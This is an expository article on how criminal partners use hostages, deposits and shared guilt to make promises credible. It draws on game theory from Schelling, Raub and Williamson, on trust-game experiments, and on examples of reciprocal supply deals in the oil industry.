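# Hostage exchange and shared guilt as commitment devices in criminal partnerships

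## Why criminal partners cannot rely on promises

People who commit crimes together depend on one another to share the proceeds and to keep quiet afterwards. Each may profit by keeping the others' share or informing on them, and the injured partner cannot sue. Economists and sociologists have studied how such partners bind themselves anyway, and one answer is the exchange of hostages. In this literature, a hostage is anything its giver values that the other party can destroy or keep if the giver breaks a promise. It may be a relative, a deposit of money, or evidence of the giver's own guilt. Hostages are one kind of commitment device, an arrangement that leaves people worse off if they go back on their word.

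The American economist Thomas Schelling supplied the standard illustration. A kidnapper would like to release a prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would happily promise silence, but the kidnapper cannot rely on the promise because, as both of them know, a freed prisoner loses nothing by talking. The two may "search desperately" for a way to make the promise binding and fail to find one, wrote Schelling (1956) in *An Essay on Bargaining*. His solution was for the prisoner to confess to something that would expose him to blackmail. A prisoner with a clean past could commit such an act in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper could then ruin the prisoner, so the prisoner would have his own reason to stay silent and the kidnapper could safely release him. The guilty secret is the hostage, which the prisoner gives and the kidnapper holds.

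Schelling found in ordinary company law that someone can gain by becoming easier to hurt. Textbooks list the right to sue and the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges. A firm that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow, because the lender would have no remedy if the firm kept the money. The right to be sued is therefore a power to make promises. It looks like a burden once a lawsuit arrives, but without it there would have been no loan. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, recounts that the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten later credited Schelling with being the first to point out how much depends on whether people can commit themselves.

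### No courts, no paper, no advertising

Criminal partners cannot make legally binding promises to each other, because courts will not enforce them. In 1725 an English highwayman, John Everet, sued his partner Joseph Williams over the division of what they had robbed on Hounslow Heath and elsewhere, and the court refused to consider the claim. No report from the time survives, so the details rest on later summaries, but the principle has lasted. Modern English judges apply it with more care. *Public Policy, Illegality and Contracts*, a 2015 public lecture from the Cambridge Private Law Centre, quotes a judgment saying that courts should not lend their authority to an agreement the law prohibits, nor refuse all help at the first hint of illegality. This approach may help a claimant whose lawful bargain had an unlawful side, but not a robber suing for half the loot.

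Governments also withhold enforcement on purpose. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, observed that refusing to enforce gambling debts, or contracts to deliver liquor under Prohibition, has always been part of discouraging those trades. People in such trades still need someone who can guarantee a promise. Schelling noted that bootleggers had no legal protection for their labels, so only the larger gangs could vouch for the quality of what they sold, which helped them towards monopoly.

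A written agreement does little to help criminal partners, because no court will enforce it and prosecutors can use it as evidence. Building a public reputation is nearly as hard, since criminals cannot freely advertise or turn to formal institutions to settle disputes or certify quality. Gambetta (2009) starts from this problem in *Codes of the Underworld*, his study of how criminals communicate. Information about who cheated whom spreads poorly and is often false, according to the sociologist Paolo Campana in *A matter of mistrust*, an article for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Joining a sworn brotherhood does not solve the problem. Campana cites the memoirs of Tommaso Buscetta, a Sicilian mafioso who became a state witness. Buscetta recalled that his colleagues rarely believed one another and were quick to allege a breach whenever something went wrong.

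### The trust game

In a trust game, one player decides whether to rely on another, who then either honors that trust or cheats. Suppose a burglar is deciding whether to hand stolen goods to a fence, a dealer who will sell them and is supposed to split the money. The payoffs below come from a laboratory experiment in Gambetta and Przepiorka (2019), *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy*, which paid them out in euros.

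| Outcome | Burglar | Fence |
|---|---|---|
| The burglar stays out | P = 4.5 | P = 4.5 |
| The burglar relies on the fence, who keeps faith | R = 6.5 | R = 6.5 |
| The burglar relies on the fence, who cheats | S = -1 | T = 8.5 |

Solving such a game starts with the last move. Once the fence has the goods, splitting the money brings the fence 6.5 and keeping it all brings 8.5. A fence who cares only about money therefore cheats, gaining T - R = 2. The burglar can work this out in advance, and stays out because relying on the fence would bring -1 and staying out brings 4.5. Both end up with 4.5, although a deal that paid each of them 6.5 was available.

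The fence and the burglar both lose from this arrangement, though neither is confused or spiteful. The fence would like to be able to make a binding promise, but words alone don't change the payoffs in the table. A penalty of 3 for cheating would reduce the fence's payoff from cheating to 5.5, less than the 6.5 from keeping faith, so the burglar could safely hand over the goods. Any certain penalty above 2 would have the same effect, because the fence gains 2 by cheating. A hostage secures a promise when the giver's expected loss of it exceeds the gain from cheating. Only the fence needs to be able to make a binding promise here, because only the fence has a chance to cheat after the other has committed.

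Not every fence would cheat, so a burglar might reasonably gamble on meeting an honest one. If the fence keeps his promise with probability p, relying on him brings the burglar 6.5p - (1 - p) on average, which exceeds 4.5 only when p is above 0.73. Compared with an honest split, the fence gains 2 by cheating and the burglar loses 7.5.

Gambetta and Przepiorka gave their subjects a variant, the venture game, in which neither player has a fixed role. Both decide simultaneously whether to go in on a joint job. If both do, a coin toss decides who guards the loot, and the guard either shares it or runs off with it. Two self-interested players expect the average of 8.5 and -1, which is 3.75, and stay out. The outcome is worse if players believe that some people are honest. Someone who means to share the loot will go in only if more than 47% of the others would share it too. Someone who means to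 run off with it needs only 20%, since half the time he wins the coin toss and takes 8.5. So if everyone believes that a third of potential partners are honest, only the cheats go in, and they cheat each other.

### The villain's paradox

Gambetta had already described a related trap among actual criminals, which he called the villain's paradox. Anyone planning a crime that takes two people must find a partner willing to break the law, then trust that partner not to cheat them. The people most willing to break the law may also be the most likely to cheat a partner. A bank cashier who wants to swindle the bank and needs a colleague to approve the payments can approach an honest colleague, who may call the police, or a crooked one, who may take the money. Even so, a 2020 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found that more than one person took part in 51% of the internal frauds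 it covered.

Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and trustworthiness in the villain's dilemma*, built the paradox into a game for 378 students in Rome, who played in fixed groups of six for 30 rounds. In each round a player could stay out and collect 2 units of experimental money, or enter and be matched with another group member. The first player in the pair rolled a die in private and reported a number. The second saw that report, then rolled and reported as well. If the numbers matched, each player earned that number. If the second player's number was one lower, the second player took the sum of both and the first got nothing. All other combinations paid zero.

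Two liars who both report 6 take 6 each from the experimenter, but the second player can report 5 and take 11. If both players were purely self-interested, the first would expect this and report 1, which the second cannot undercut. Both would then earn 1, less than they would get by staying out. Honest players should also stay out, since truthful reports earn only 1.07 on average. Entering makes sense only for someone who expects a partner to lie to the experimenter but not betray an accomplice.

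The researchers varied what players could learn about each other. Some saw only the number their current partner had reported in the previous round. Others also saw a shape identifying the partner, so they could track individuals over time. A third set saw the latest reports and shapes of everyone in the group who had played.

| What players saw | Chose to enter | Both reported 6 | Second player undercut the first |
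|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's last report | 84.0% | 9.0% | 37.4% |
| Partner's last report and identity | 81.9% | 11.7% | 38.8% |
| Everyone's last report and identity | 93.7% | 38.8% | 31.2% |

Public records greatly increased the rewards of crime but reduced betrayal by less. Pairs who could see the whole group's record reached the best joint outcome more than three times as often as the others, yet almost a third of their partnerships still ended with one player robbing the other. Knowing only one's own partner's identity made almost no difference. The effect of public records was clearest when a first player trusted the second by reporting a 6. With public records, 74% of second players matched it, compared with 45% and 42% in the other two conditions. Reporting a 6 therefore paid about 4.4 units on average with public records and between 2.5 and 2.7 without, against 2 units for staying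 out. Cooperation did not collapse as pure self-interest would imply, but without public records trusting a partner was risky and paid little more than staying out, and fewer people entered as the rounds went on.

By chance, 36% of the students in the public condition had taken part in laboratory experiments before, compared with 5% and 11% in the other two conditions. That group had also lied more when playing alone. The results held when Andrighetto and colleagues adjusted for this, and the imbalance should have raised betrayal in the public condition, where it was lowest.

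The experiment supports the half of the paradox about dishonest people making worse accomplices. Before the main game, every student privately rolled a die ten times and reported the results for money, which gave a rough measure of individual dishonesty. A student whose average report was one point higher was 5.6 percentage points more likely to undercut a partner later. However, dishonest students were no keener than others to enter, and nearly everyone did. This may be due to the setting and may not hold for real crimes. Few people feel guilty about taking a few euros from a researcher, and no student could have reported another to the police. The cashier struggles to find willing partners because approaching the wrong colleague is dangerous, and the students did not face that danger.

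### Substitutes for courts

Criminals have other ways to make promises credible, and they do not need hostages when these work. Partners who expect to deal again may keep their promises to protect future profits, and Schelling suggested dividing a large bargain into small steps so that each partner has later dealings to protect. Reputation helped in some drug markets, but Gambetta thought the underworld rarely had the conditions it requires, which are reliable news, partners who are easy to identify again, and long-lived firms. Violence punishes cheats, but it also attracts the police and frightens one's own associates. Relatives may share an interest in the business, and they are easier to trace and punish than strangers. In *Cooperation in criminal organizations*, Campana and Varese (2013) studied police wiretaps of a Camorra clan near Naples and a Russian mafia group in Rome, and found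 more cooperation between kin than between non-kin.

The prospect of future deals does not always stop a fence from cheating a burglar. Suppose a burglar who has been cheated never comes back. The fence gains 2 by cheating today and loses 2 on every later deal, the difference between 6.5 and 4.5, so honesty pays if the fence expects at least one more deal. If running off with a single large haul would bring 30, however, cheating gains 23.5, and the fence would have to expect almost twelve further deals for honesty to pay. A one-off job offers no further deals at all. Reputation could still deter the fence if the burglar could warn others, but partners from different cities with no acquaintances in common have nobody to warn. They are also unlikely to be related, and a burglar who does not know where the fence lives can do little to threaten the fence.

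## How giving a hostage makes a promise credible

A burglar can rely on a fence, even in a one-off deal between strangers, if the fence first hands over something he values. The burglar holds it while the fence sells the goods and returns it once they have split the money. The sociologists Jeroen Weesie and Werner Raub analyzed this arrangement as a game in 1996, and Raub later added complications that real partners would face.

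### The hostage game

The simplest version, from Raub's *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (2009), adds one move to the start of the trust game. The fence decides whether to put up a hostage worth K to him. The burglar sees his choice, then either stays out or hands over the goods. If the burglar hands them over, the fence splits the money or runs off with it. If the fence has put up a hostage, he loses it only if he runs off with the money. Otherwise he gets it back. For now, putting up the hostage is free, and the burglar gains nothing if the fence loses it.

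A fence who cheats loses the hostage, a penalty of K, so splitting the money is the fence's better choice if K > T - R, which is 2 here. The burglar can work this out too, and so has reason to believe the fence's promise to split.

| Value of hostage to the fence | Fence's payoff if he cheats | Fence's payoff if he keeps faith | Burglar's choice | Each ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hostage | 8.5 | 6.5 | Stays out | 4.5 |
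| 1.5 | 7 | 6.5 | Stays out | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 6.5 | Hands over the goods | 6.5 |
| 30 | -21.5 | 6.5 | Hands over the goods | 6.5 |

A fence who gives a hostage worth 3 ends up with 6.5, and one who gives nothing ends up with 4.5, so he will give one voluntarily. The burglar in effect promises to hand over the goods if there is a hostage and threatens to stay out if there isn't. The promise and the threat are both credible because the burglar would want to carry them out when the time came.

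The hostage only has to cancel the fence's temptation, so the burglar's possible loss of 7.5 does not appear in the condition. The hostage's resale price does not matter either. A photograph of a dead parent could bind a fence who treasures it, provided the burglar knows that he does, as the simple game assumes. The large haul that would have taken almost twelve further deals to protect requires a hostage worth more than 23.5 to the fence.

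This assumes that a fence who cheats always loses the hostage. If he loses it only half the time, perhaps because the burglar doesn't always notice the theft or is reluctant to punish it, K must exceed 4 for the expected loss to exceed 2.

An employer can make a promise to pay credible in a similar way by tearing a banknote in two, giving the worker one half in advance, and handing over the other when the work is done. Each half is worthless alone, so the employer saves nothing by refusing to pay. *Indenture as a Commitment Device in Self-Enforced Contracts* tested this in an experiment with people who had no history of dealing with each other, and cooperation rates were high and stable.

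### Binding, compensation and signaling

In *Hostage Posting as a Mechanism of Trust*, Raub (2004) built a single model in which a hostage gives the person who posts it an incentive to keep a promise, may compensate a victim of cheating, and may reveal what kind of partner that person is.

In Schelling's example, the kidnapped prisoner's confession serves only to bind him to silence. If he talked to the police anyway, exposing him would not keep the kidnapper out of jail.

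A cash deposit that goes to the burglar if the fence cheats also compensates the burglar. A deposit of 1.5 is too small to deter the fence, who would still get 7 by cheating, but it would leave the cheated burglar with 0.5 instead of -1. The burglar would then take the risk if he believed that at least 67% of fences were honest, rather than 73%. With a deposit of 5.5, a cheated burglar would be no worse off than if he had stayed out. Raub's own example is an employee who signs a contract to repay some of the cost of his training if he quits early. The contract makes quitting less attractive and gives the employer some money back if the employee does quit.

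Raub illustrates signaling with an employee who buys a house near a new job. The house is worth nothing to the employer, but the expense of moving again would discourage the employee from leaving. An employee who expects a better offer from another city would also weaken his position in negotiating it by settling down, while one who expects no offer doesn't have this reason to avoid buying. The employer can't see which employees expect offers, so the purchase is useful evidence of who plans to stay.

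A passport could do the same for the fence. Suppose some fences cannot run off with the money because they look after a sick relative in town, while others can leave the country tomorrow, and the burglar cannot tell them apart. If a fence hands over his passport for a month, he loses, say, 1 if he is staying and 2.5 if he wants to be free to leave. Either type would lose a further 3 if he never got it back.

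The fence who is staying gets 6.5 - 1 = 5.5 if he hands over his passport and 4.5 if he doesn't, so he hands it over. If the fence who could leave hands his over, he gets 6.5 - 2.5 = 4 by dealing honestly or 8.5 - 3 - 2.5 = 3 by cheating. He does better by keeping his passport and forgoing the deal. So only the fences who are staying hand over their passports, and the burglar can safely deal with anyone who does.

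This depends on one kind of fence losing more than the other by giving up the passport. If each lost only 1, both would do it and the burglar could not tell them apart. The burglar could still rely on them, because a hostage worth 3 is enough to stop the fence who could have run from doing so. In Raub's model a reliable partner is one who has no opportunity to cheat, though he notes that assuming a conscience instead leads to similar results.

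Some evidence suggests that costly commitments separate cooperators from selfish people. The Czech research group LEVYNA ran three studies, with more than 2,200 participants, of acts that demonstrate commitment to a group. Costly signals distinguished cooperators more clearly when participants had to decide quickly.

### Costs, accidents and the size of the hostage

Giving a hostage usually leaves the giver worse off in some ways even if the deal goes well. He cannot use it in the meantime, may have to pay someone to watch over the arrangement, and is less free to adapt if circumstances change. The holder may also keep the hostage. The fence bears these losses and risks whether or not the burglar then trusts him. A successful deal is worth R - P = 2 more to the fence than staying out, so he will not give a hostage if doing so lowers his payoff by more than 2, however well it would bind him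 to his promise.

The simple game also implies that a fence who means to keep his promise will be as happy to put up a hostage worth 30 as one worth 3, because he expects to get either back. Raub found this hard to believe. In practice people limit what they put at risk. For example, contracts that make employees repay training costs are fairly common, but they cover only part of the cost.

Raub's explanation is that honest people sometimes lose their hostages. Suppose the fence sells the goods and sends the burglar's share by courier, but thieves rob the courier. The burglar receives nothing, just as if the fence had stolen the money. In Raub's model, the fence loses the hostage in both cases. It would be hard to make an exception for honest fences, since one who had stolen the money could also claim that the courier was robbed.

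If accidents like this happen with probability a, an honest fence earns 6.5 - aK on average. He gets 4.5 by staying out, so putting up the hostage is worthwhile for him only if K is less than 2/a. Accidents also make honesty less attractive compared with cheating, because an honest fence may still lose his hostage. K must therefore now be greater than 2/(1 - a) to keep him honest.

| Chance of an accident | K must be more than | K must be less than | Honest fence's average payoff, K = 3 | Honest fence's average payoff, K = 30 |
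|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | No limit | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 5% | 2.11 | 40 | 6.35 | 5 |
| 10% | 2.22 | 20 | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| 25% | 2.67 | 8 | 5.75 | -1 |

If the chance of an accident is 10%, a fence who puts up a hostage worth 30 does worse on average than if he had stayed out of the deal, even if he never cheats. With a hostage worth 3, he loses only 0.3 on average and is deterred from cheating just as well. As accidents become more common, the smallest hostage that deters cheating and the largest one he would put up get closer in value. They meet at K = 4 when the chance is 50%, and above that chance no hostage works. The range narrows further if putting up the hostage has its own cost. With a 10% chance of an accident, a cost of 1 lowers the most he would put up from 20 to 10.

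Some hostages are hard to scale to the size of a deal. A fence can deposit 3 instead of 30, but if the only secret he can offer is a murder, he may reasonably decide that no ordinary deal is worth the risk of the secret getting out by mistake.

Accidents also hurt the burglar, and a hostage that only keeps the fence honest doesn't compensate for them. If an honest fence's couriers lose the money 40% of the time, the burglar gets 0.6 × 6.5 - 0.4 × 1 = 3.5 on average, less than the 4.5 from staying out, and will refuse the deal even if certain that the fence is honest. If the hostage is a cash deposit of 4 that goes to the burglar whenever the money fails to arrive, the burglar's average rises to 5.1. The fence gets 4.9 by keeping his promise, against 4.5 for either cheating or staying out, so he will also accept. With these payoffs, the burglar needs some compensation once accidents happen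 more than about 27% of the time. Raub's general result is that if the risk of mishaps is high enough, the hostage has to be worth something to its holder as well as to its giver. A guilty secret would usually be worth nothing to its holder.

### Experiments with deposits

Bracht and Feltovich (2007), in *Efficiency in the trust game*, tested the binding condition quite directly. One player, the investor, had 2 units of money and could keep or invest them. An investment quadrupled to 8 and went to the other player, the allocator, who could split it evenly or keep it all. Keeping it all brought the allocator 4 more than splitting. Before the investor decided, the allocator could put money in escrow, which they would lose if they kept all the proceeds. The forfeited money disappeared, so it could bind the allocator but not compensate the investor.

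In theory, an escrow deposit should work only if it is greater than 4, and the results roughly matched this. When allocators could choose a deposit that large, they nearly always did, investors generally invested, and allocators generally split the proceeds. When only a small deposit or none was available, investors started out investing at similar rates, but allocators split the proceeds much less often, and investment declined over the rounds, in some cases to zero. Small deposits did somewhat better than no deposit, which the theory does not predict, although the difference in how allocators behaved faded with experience.

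It made little difference whether allocators chose the deposit or the experimenters imposed it. Bracht and Feltovich found only weak evidence of signaling. In early rounds, investors were more trusting when an allocator had chosen a small deposit that was the largest available, as if this showed good intentions. Those allocators were no more likely to split the money, and investors eventually learned to ignore the choice.

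However, some people don't cooperate even when it is in their interest. Bracht and Feltovich describe an experiment by James Andreoni and Hal Varian in which players could offer to pay each other for cooperating. When the offers were large enough to make cooperation the selfish choice, only about 70% cooperated.

Earlier experiments used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or cheat. Each does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. In a typical hostage version, the players first decide separately whether to deposit money that they will lose if they cheat. They then see each other's decisions and play the game. Keren and Raub (1993), in *Resolving social conflicts through hostage posting*, worked out when such deposits should produce cooperation and tested the theory in several experiments.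 Raub and Keren (1993), in *Hostages as a commitment device*, also tested a model empirically.

Raub reviewed the 1993 test and later work by Chris Snijders and Vincent Buskens, and concluded that hostages have a strong effect on trust and cooperation when they compensate the victim. This doesn't quite fit the simple theory. If a deposit is large enough to bind, and nothing can go wrong by accident, a player who believes the partner will follow the incentives shouldn't care who receives the forfeited money. The most likely explanation seems to be that people aren't sure their partners will follow the incentives, and compensation protects them if the partners don't. Andreoni and Varian's 70% figure suggests these doubts are reasonable.

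*Restoring trustworthiness after adverse events* (Nakayachi and Watabe, 2005) gives more support to signaling. Its experiments compared hostages that people offered with identical hostages that someone else demanded. In the first experiment, 198 Japanese undergraduates read a real news report about a manufacturer that had recalled 1,073 electric pianos because of a risk of electric shock. The researchers then told them that the company had accepted inspections by an outside committee and promised to close the factory if the committee found any deception. Half read that the company had volunteered this, and half that it had agreed after demands from the government and consumer groups. In both versions the committee found no problems and disbanded, so the hostage was no longer in force when the students gave their opinions.

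The students in Nakayachi and Watabe's study rated the company's motives at 3.81 out of 5 if it had volunteered and 2.77 if it had given in to demands. They also rated the company as more competent if it had volunteered (3.54 versus 2.94).

The second experiment, in which 307 of 313 students gave complete answers, concerned a fast food chain that had used chicken from Thailand during an outbreak of bird flu. This time the researchers measured opinions before and after the story, and added a group who read about no hostage. Ratings of the chain's motives fell by 0.86 points with no hostage, 0.70 with an imposed one and only 0.02 with a voluntary one. The difference between the first two was too small to be reliable. But who had proposed the inspections made almost no difference to whether students intended to eat there in future. The scores were 3.73 with a voluntary hostage, 3.71 with an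 imposed one and 3.33 with none. A clean inspection may have reassured customers whoever had asked for it.

The third experiment used cash, because answering a questionnaire about a restaurant is very different from trusting a stranger with money. Each of 44 students received 500 yen, about $5, and could send some or all of it to a partner, who was secretly one of the experimenters. The partner would take the money to another room, where staff would triple it, and could then either come back and split everything or leave the building. If the student sent the full 500 yen, the partner could leave with 2,000 or return and end up with 1,000, so the partner could gain at most 1,000 yen by leaving.

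Before the student decided, the partner left a wallet and a mobile phone in the room, which the researchers had already checked that students valued at more than 2,000 yen. Some students saw the partner offer to do this, and others saw the experimenter tell the partner to. Both groups sent about the same amount, as the binding condition implies they should, but students rated the partner who volunteered as more trustworthy, by 5.32 to 4.20 on a nine-point scale. The experimenter then pretended to have made a mistake and restarted the game, and this time the partner took the wallet and phone along. Students whose partner had volunteered sent more than before, and students whose partner had been told to leave the items sent less.

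So a voluntary hostage seems to affect trust mostly after the giver has taken it back. While the partner's phone was in the room, participants didn't have to wonder about the partner's character. This fits with Bracht and Feltovich's finding that large deposits worked equally well whether or not allocators had chosen them. Nakayachi and Watabe analyzed only 43 students, though, and the difference between the groups' changes barely reached statistical significance. The experimenters also arranged for the partner to come back every time, so the experiment could measure whether hostages make people trusting, but not whether they make people honest.

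*Fostering cooperation through the enhancement of own vulnerability* (2013) describes a Prisoner's Dilemma that comes closer to criminals' habits. Players could make themselves more vulnerable to punishment by the other player, either all at once or in steps that depended on what the other did. Subjects learned to cooperate only when they had this option. Gambetta and Przepiorka found that students would even reveal compromising information about themselves to foster cooperation.

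None of these people risked arrest, and most stood to lose only a few dollars. The experiments show that people with no criminal experience can understand a hostage and often respond to it as the theory implies, so the device is less likely to depend on an underworld code. They are much weaker evidence of how people behave when the hostage is a prison sentence, or when an honest partner may lose it through bad luck. Raub proposed varying the chance of such accidents in the laboratory, and predicted that compensation would matter more as they became more likely.

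The deposits in Bracht and Feltovich's game were also safer than they would be in a burglary. An allocator who split the money was certain to get the escrow deposit back, because the investor never controlled it, whereas a fence who leaves cash with a burglar has to hope the burglar will return it.

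## Why both sides give a hostage

A deposit protects the burglar from the fence, but the burglar may decide to keep it. In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the American economist Oliver Williamson studied this problem among lawful firms. He thought economists and lawyers were too quick to assume that courts enforce business promises cheaply and with full knowledge of the facts. Because courts often fall short of this, he argued, firms look for other ways to protect their deals and often use the equivalent of hostages.

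### A hostage against a cancelled order

Williamson modeled the argument in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). A buyer orders a product now and decides later whether to take delivery, once he knows what his own customers will pay. The producer can use general-purpose equipment, which would serve other customers equally well, or special equipment that is cheaper to run but useful only for this order.

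In a made-up example, a product will be worth between 0 and 100 to the buyer, with every value equally likely. Making it costs 50 with general equipment. With special equipment it costs 20, but the producer must first spend 12 that he can never recover. A single company that owned both businesses would choose the special equipment, because it would earn 20 on average, compared with 12.5 with the general equipment.

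A separate producer has to worry that the buyer will cancel. If cancelling is free, he must recover his 12 from the orders that go through, so he has to charge 40 to break even. The buyer then cancels whenever the product is worth less than 40 to him, even though it costs only 20 to make.

Suppose the buyer instead deposits 12, which the producer keeps if the buyer cancels. The producer now recovers his 12 either way and can charge 32. A buyer who finds the product is worth only 25 will still take it, since he would rather lose 7 than 12.

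| Arrangement | Price | Buyer takes delivery if the product is worth more than | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General equipment | 50 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Special equipment, no hostage | 40 | 40 | 18 |
| Special equipment, hostage of 12 | 32 | 20 | 20 |

Competition leaves producers only breaking even in each case, so the buyer gets the whole benefit of the hostage and has good reason to offer one. If the deposit were smaller, or worth less to the producer than to the buyer, the producer would have to raise the price.

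### How the producer can cheat

Williamson gave three reasons to doubt that money is the ideal hostage here. One is that the producer may provoke a cancellation. In the example he earns 12 by delivering and 12 by keeping the deposit, so if delivery becomes even slightly inconvenient, he will hope that the buyer cancels. Williamson drew on an analysis by Kenneth Clarkson, Roger Miller and Timothy Muris of how a producer could do this. He might withhold information that the buyer needs while keeping to the letter of the contract, or do the bare minimum when the job calls for more, and either would be hard to detect and even harder to prove.

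The buyer may also be unable to tell whether the producer ever bought the special equipment. A producer who spends 4, claims he spent 12 and keeps the deposit on a technicality makes a profit of 8 without delivering anything. The danger is greater if he can use the equipment to enter the buyer's market. Finally, no contract covers everything that might happen, and even a producer who has been honest so far can drive a hard bargain over the gaps.

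Williamson used the term expropriation for cases where the holder keeps the hostage although the giver has kept the promise. Buyers who expect this will insist on better terms, which uses up some of what the hostage saved. A fence who leaves a deposit with a burglar has more to fear than a legitimate buyer does, because the burglar can leave with the money without needing a technicality to justify keeping it.

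### Precious to the giver, worthless to the holder

Williamson describes a king who has to give up one of his two daughters as a hostage. If everyone knows he loves both equally, he is "better advised to offer the ugly one". Either daughter would bind him equally well, but the holder will be less tempted to keep the one he finds unattractive.

Williamson advised the king to offer a princess the holder doesn't want, but he meant this only for screening, where the hostage has to show what kind of partner the giver is and the holder has little reason to fear a cancelled order. Where orders may be cancelled, the producer needs a hostage valuable enough to pay for his equipment, and an unwanted princess isn't. The burglar's case is closer to the king's. If the hostage keeps the fence honest, the burglar has no theft to be compensated for, though he may still want compensation for accidents.

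Suppose the burglar can take the hostage and then call off the deal. He would end up with 4.5 plus the hostage's value to him, compared with 6.5 from an honest split, so he will go through with the deal only if the hostage is worth less than 2 to him. To deter the fence from cheating, it must also be worth more than 2 to the fence.

| Hostage | Worth to the fence | Worth to the burglar | Does it keep the fence honest? | Does the burglar go ahead? |
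|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cash deposit | 1.5 | 1.5 | No | No |
| Larger cash deposit | 3 | 3 | Yes | No, he keeps it and has 7.5 |
| Inherited watch | 3 | 1 | Yes | Yes, since keeping it leaves him with 5.5 |
| Family photograph | 3 | 0 | Yes | Yes, since keeping it leaves him with 4.5 |

Cash is worth the same to the burglar and the fence, so with these payoffs any deposit large enough to deter the fence from cheating would also tempt the burglar to steal it. Cash would work if the fence's gain from cheating, T - R, were smaller than the burglar's gain from the deal, R - P. For example, if running off with the goods brought the fence only 1 extra, a deposit of 1.5 would deter him without tempting the burglar.

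A cash deposit can insure the burglar against accidents, but it also gives him a reason to cheat. When couriers lost the money 40% of the time, a deposit of 4 made the deal worthwhile for him, with an expected payoff of 5.1. He could get 8.5, however, by keeping both the deposit and the goods.

### From one hostage to two

The fence can protect himself by taking a hostage from the burglar as well. Suppose each puts up something worth 5 to himself and 2.5 to the other. The fence would be foolish to give a hostage without taking one, because the burglar could keep it, call off the deal and end up with 4.5 + 2.5 = 7. If the fence also holds the burglar's hostage and will keep it in return, calling off the deal leaves the burglar with 4.5 + 2.5 - 5 = 2, and he does much better to go ahead.

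The fence also has a reason not to cheat. If he runs off with the money, he loses his own hostage but keeps the burglar's, which leaves him with 8.5 - 5 + 2.5 = 6, less than the 6.5 he would get by splitting the money. To deter him, the hostage he loses must be worth over 2 more to him than the one he keeps.

Swapping equal sums of cash would not deter criminal partners from cheating. If a fence and a burglar each gave the other 5 in cash, the fence could cheat, lose his deposit, keep the burglar's and end up where he would have been without any hostages. Exchange lets partners use hostages that the recipient would be too tempted to keep if only one side gave one, but each partner must still value his own hostage more than the other's.

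Williamson's lawful example of two-sided exposure is the oil industry, where rival companies sometimes supply each other. In Canada, Imperial provided Shell with fuel in the Maritime provinces and received fuel from Shell in Montreal. Williamson suggested that each company had added capacity it would not have built without expecting to supply the other. If either pulled out, both would have spare capacity they could use only at a loss. The usual explanation was that such swaps save the cost of hauling fuel across the country, but one-way sales would save it too.

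He gave the example of two companies trading a product that costs 1 to make and sells for 2. By the time of delivery, the buyer's customers may be willing to pay 4, slightly less than 2, or nothing. A company that only buys will refuse delivery if its customers will pay slightly less than 2, because it would lose a little on each unit. This is wasteful, because the product is worth almost twice what it costs to make. If the companies buy from each other and cancelling one sale cancels both, a company that refuses delivery also loses the profit of 1 on its own sale. Both then accept delivery unless customers will pay nothing, in which case it is better not to make the product.

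Each company keeps its own hostage, a refinery that loses some of its value if the trade ends. Neither company can steal the other's hostage, and nobody has to return one or decide whether to destroy it. A smuggler who buys a boat suited only to one supplier's route is in a similar position if the supplier has turned down other smugglers to work with him. A burglar and a fence who meet for a single job have made no such investments. Williamson stressed that the argument justifies reciprocal trade only when both sides have specialized investments at stake.

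Some evidence comes from a Canadian government study of the oil industry, published in 1981, which quoted the companies' internal documents. Gulf wrote that the industry would grudgingly accept a newcomer who had "paid his ante" by investing in refining, distribution and sales. The others refused to supply companies that hadn't invested enough, or gave them worse terms. This fits Williamson's theory, since a company with no investment would lose little by leaving. The documents also fit the investigators' view that the large refiners were restricting competition. Imperial also made Shell pay more if it grew faster than "normal growth rates", which is harder to explain as protection against a partner who might quit. Williamson himself thought the efficiency argument was stronger for the ante than for the limits on growth.

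### Who decides that someone has cheated

An exchange of hostages needs rules about when a player loses his hostage and what then happens to it, which Weesie and Raub discussed in 1996. Under one simple rule, every player would put up a hostage and lose it only if he cheated a partner who kept faith. Because everyone has to take part, nobody faces a partner who has risked nothing. Taking a player's hostage only when he alone cheats protects honest players, and it avoids destroying two hostages when both have cheated and there is no honest player to protect.

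Suppose that both partners can cheat, that they decide at the same time, and that each gets 4.5 if both cheat. Each has given a hostage worth 3 to himself and nothing to the other. Cheating an honest partner now brings 5.5 instead of 8.5, so it is better to be honest and get 6.5. But a player who expects his partner to cheat will still cheat, since he would get -1 by being honest and 4.5 by cheating. However, someone who expects both to cheat has little reason to go to the trouble of giving a hostage, so the offer itself may reassure the partner.

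Lawful businesses can have a third party, such as an arbitrator, apply such a rule. Williamson noted that utilities charge customers for a connection before supplying them, and that a regulator can stop a company from exploiting people who have already paid.

Criminals would struggle to find a third party they could trust to hold both hostages, because he could sell them or one partner could bribe him. A mafia boss might be able to enforce the agreement, but Gambetta and Przepiorka point out that relying on a mafia means handing control to someone potentially dangerous.

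Without an outsider to settle disputes, each partner decides whether the other has cheated, and may profit from deciding that he has. Partners may also disagree in good faith. If thieves rob the fence's courier, the burglar may think the fence stole the money and keep the fence's hostage. The fence knows he didn't steal it, so he thinks the burglar is cheating him and keeps the burglar's hostage in return. Each loses something worth 5 to him and gains something worth 2.5, although both tried to be honest. Exchanging hostages therefore protects partners better against deliberate cheating than against accidents that look like cheating.

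### Giving first and getting the hostage back

Somebody usually has to hand over a hostage first. If the fence's hostage is worth 3 to him and 0.5 to the burglar, he can go first fairly safely, because a burglar who took it and left would have only 5, less than the 6.5 he can expect from finishing the exchange and the deal. Going first is riskier when each hostage is worth 5 to its giver and 2.5 to its holder, because a burglar who left would then have 7. The partners could instead divide each hostage into five equal parts and take turns handing them over. A burglar who left with the first part would have 4.5 + 0.5 = 5, and leaving later would bring him less, because he would have given up parts of his own hostage. This might work with jewelry, but it can't be done with a hostage who is a person, such as a brother.

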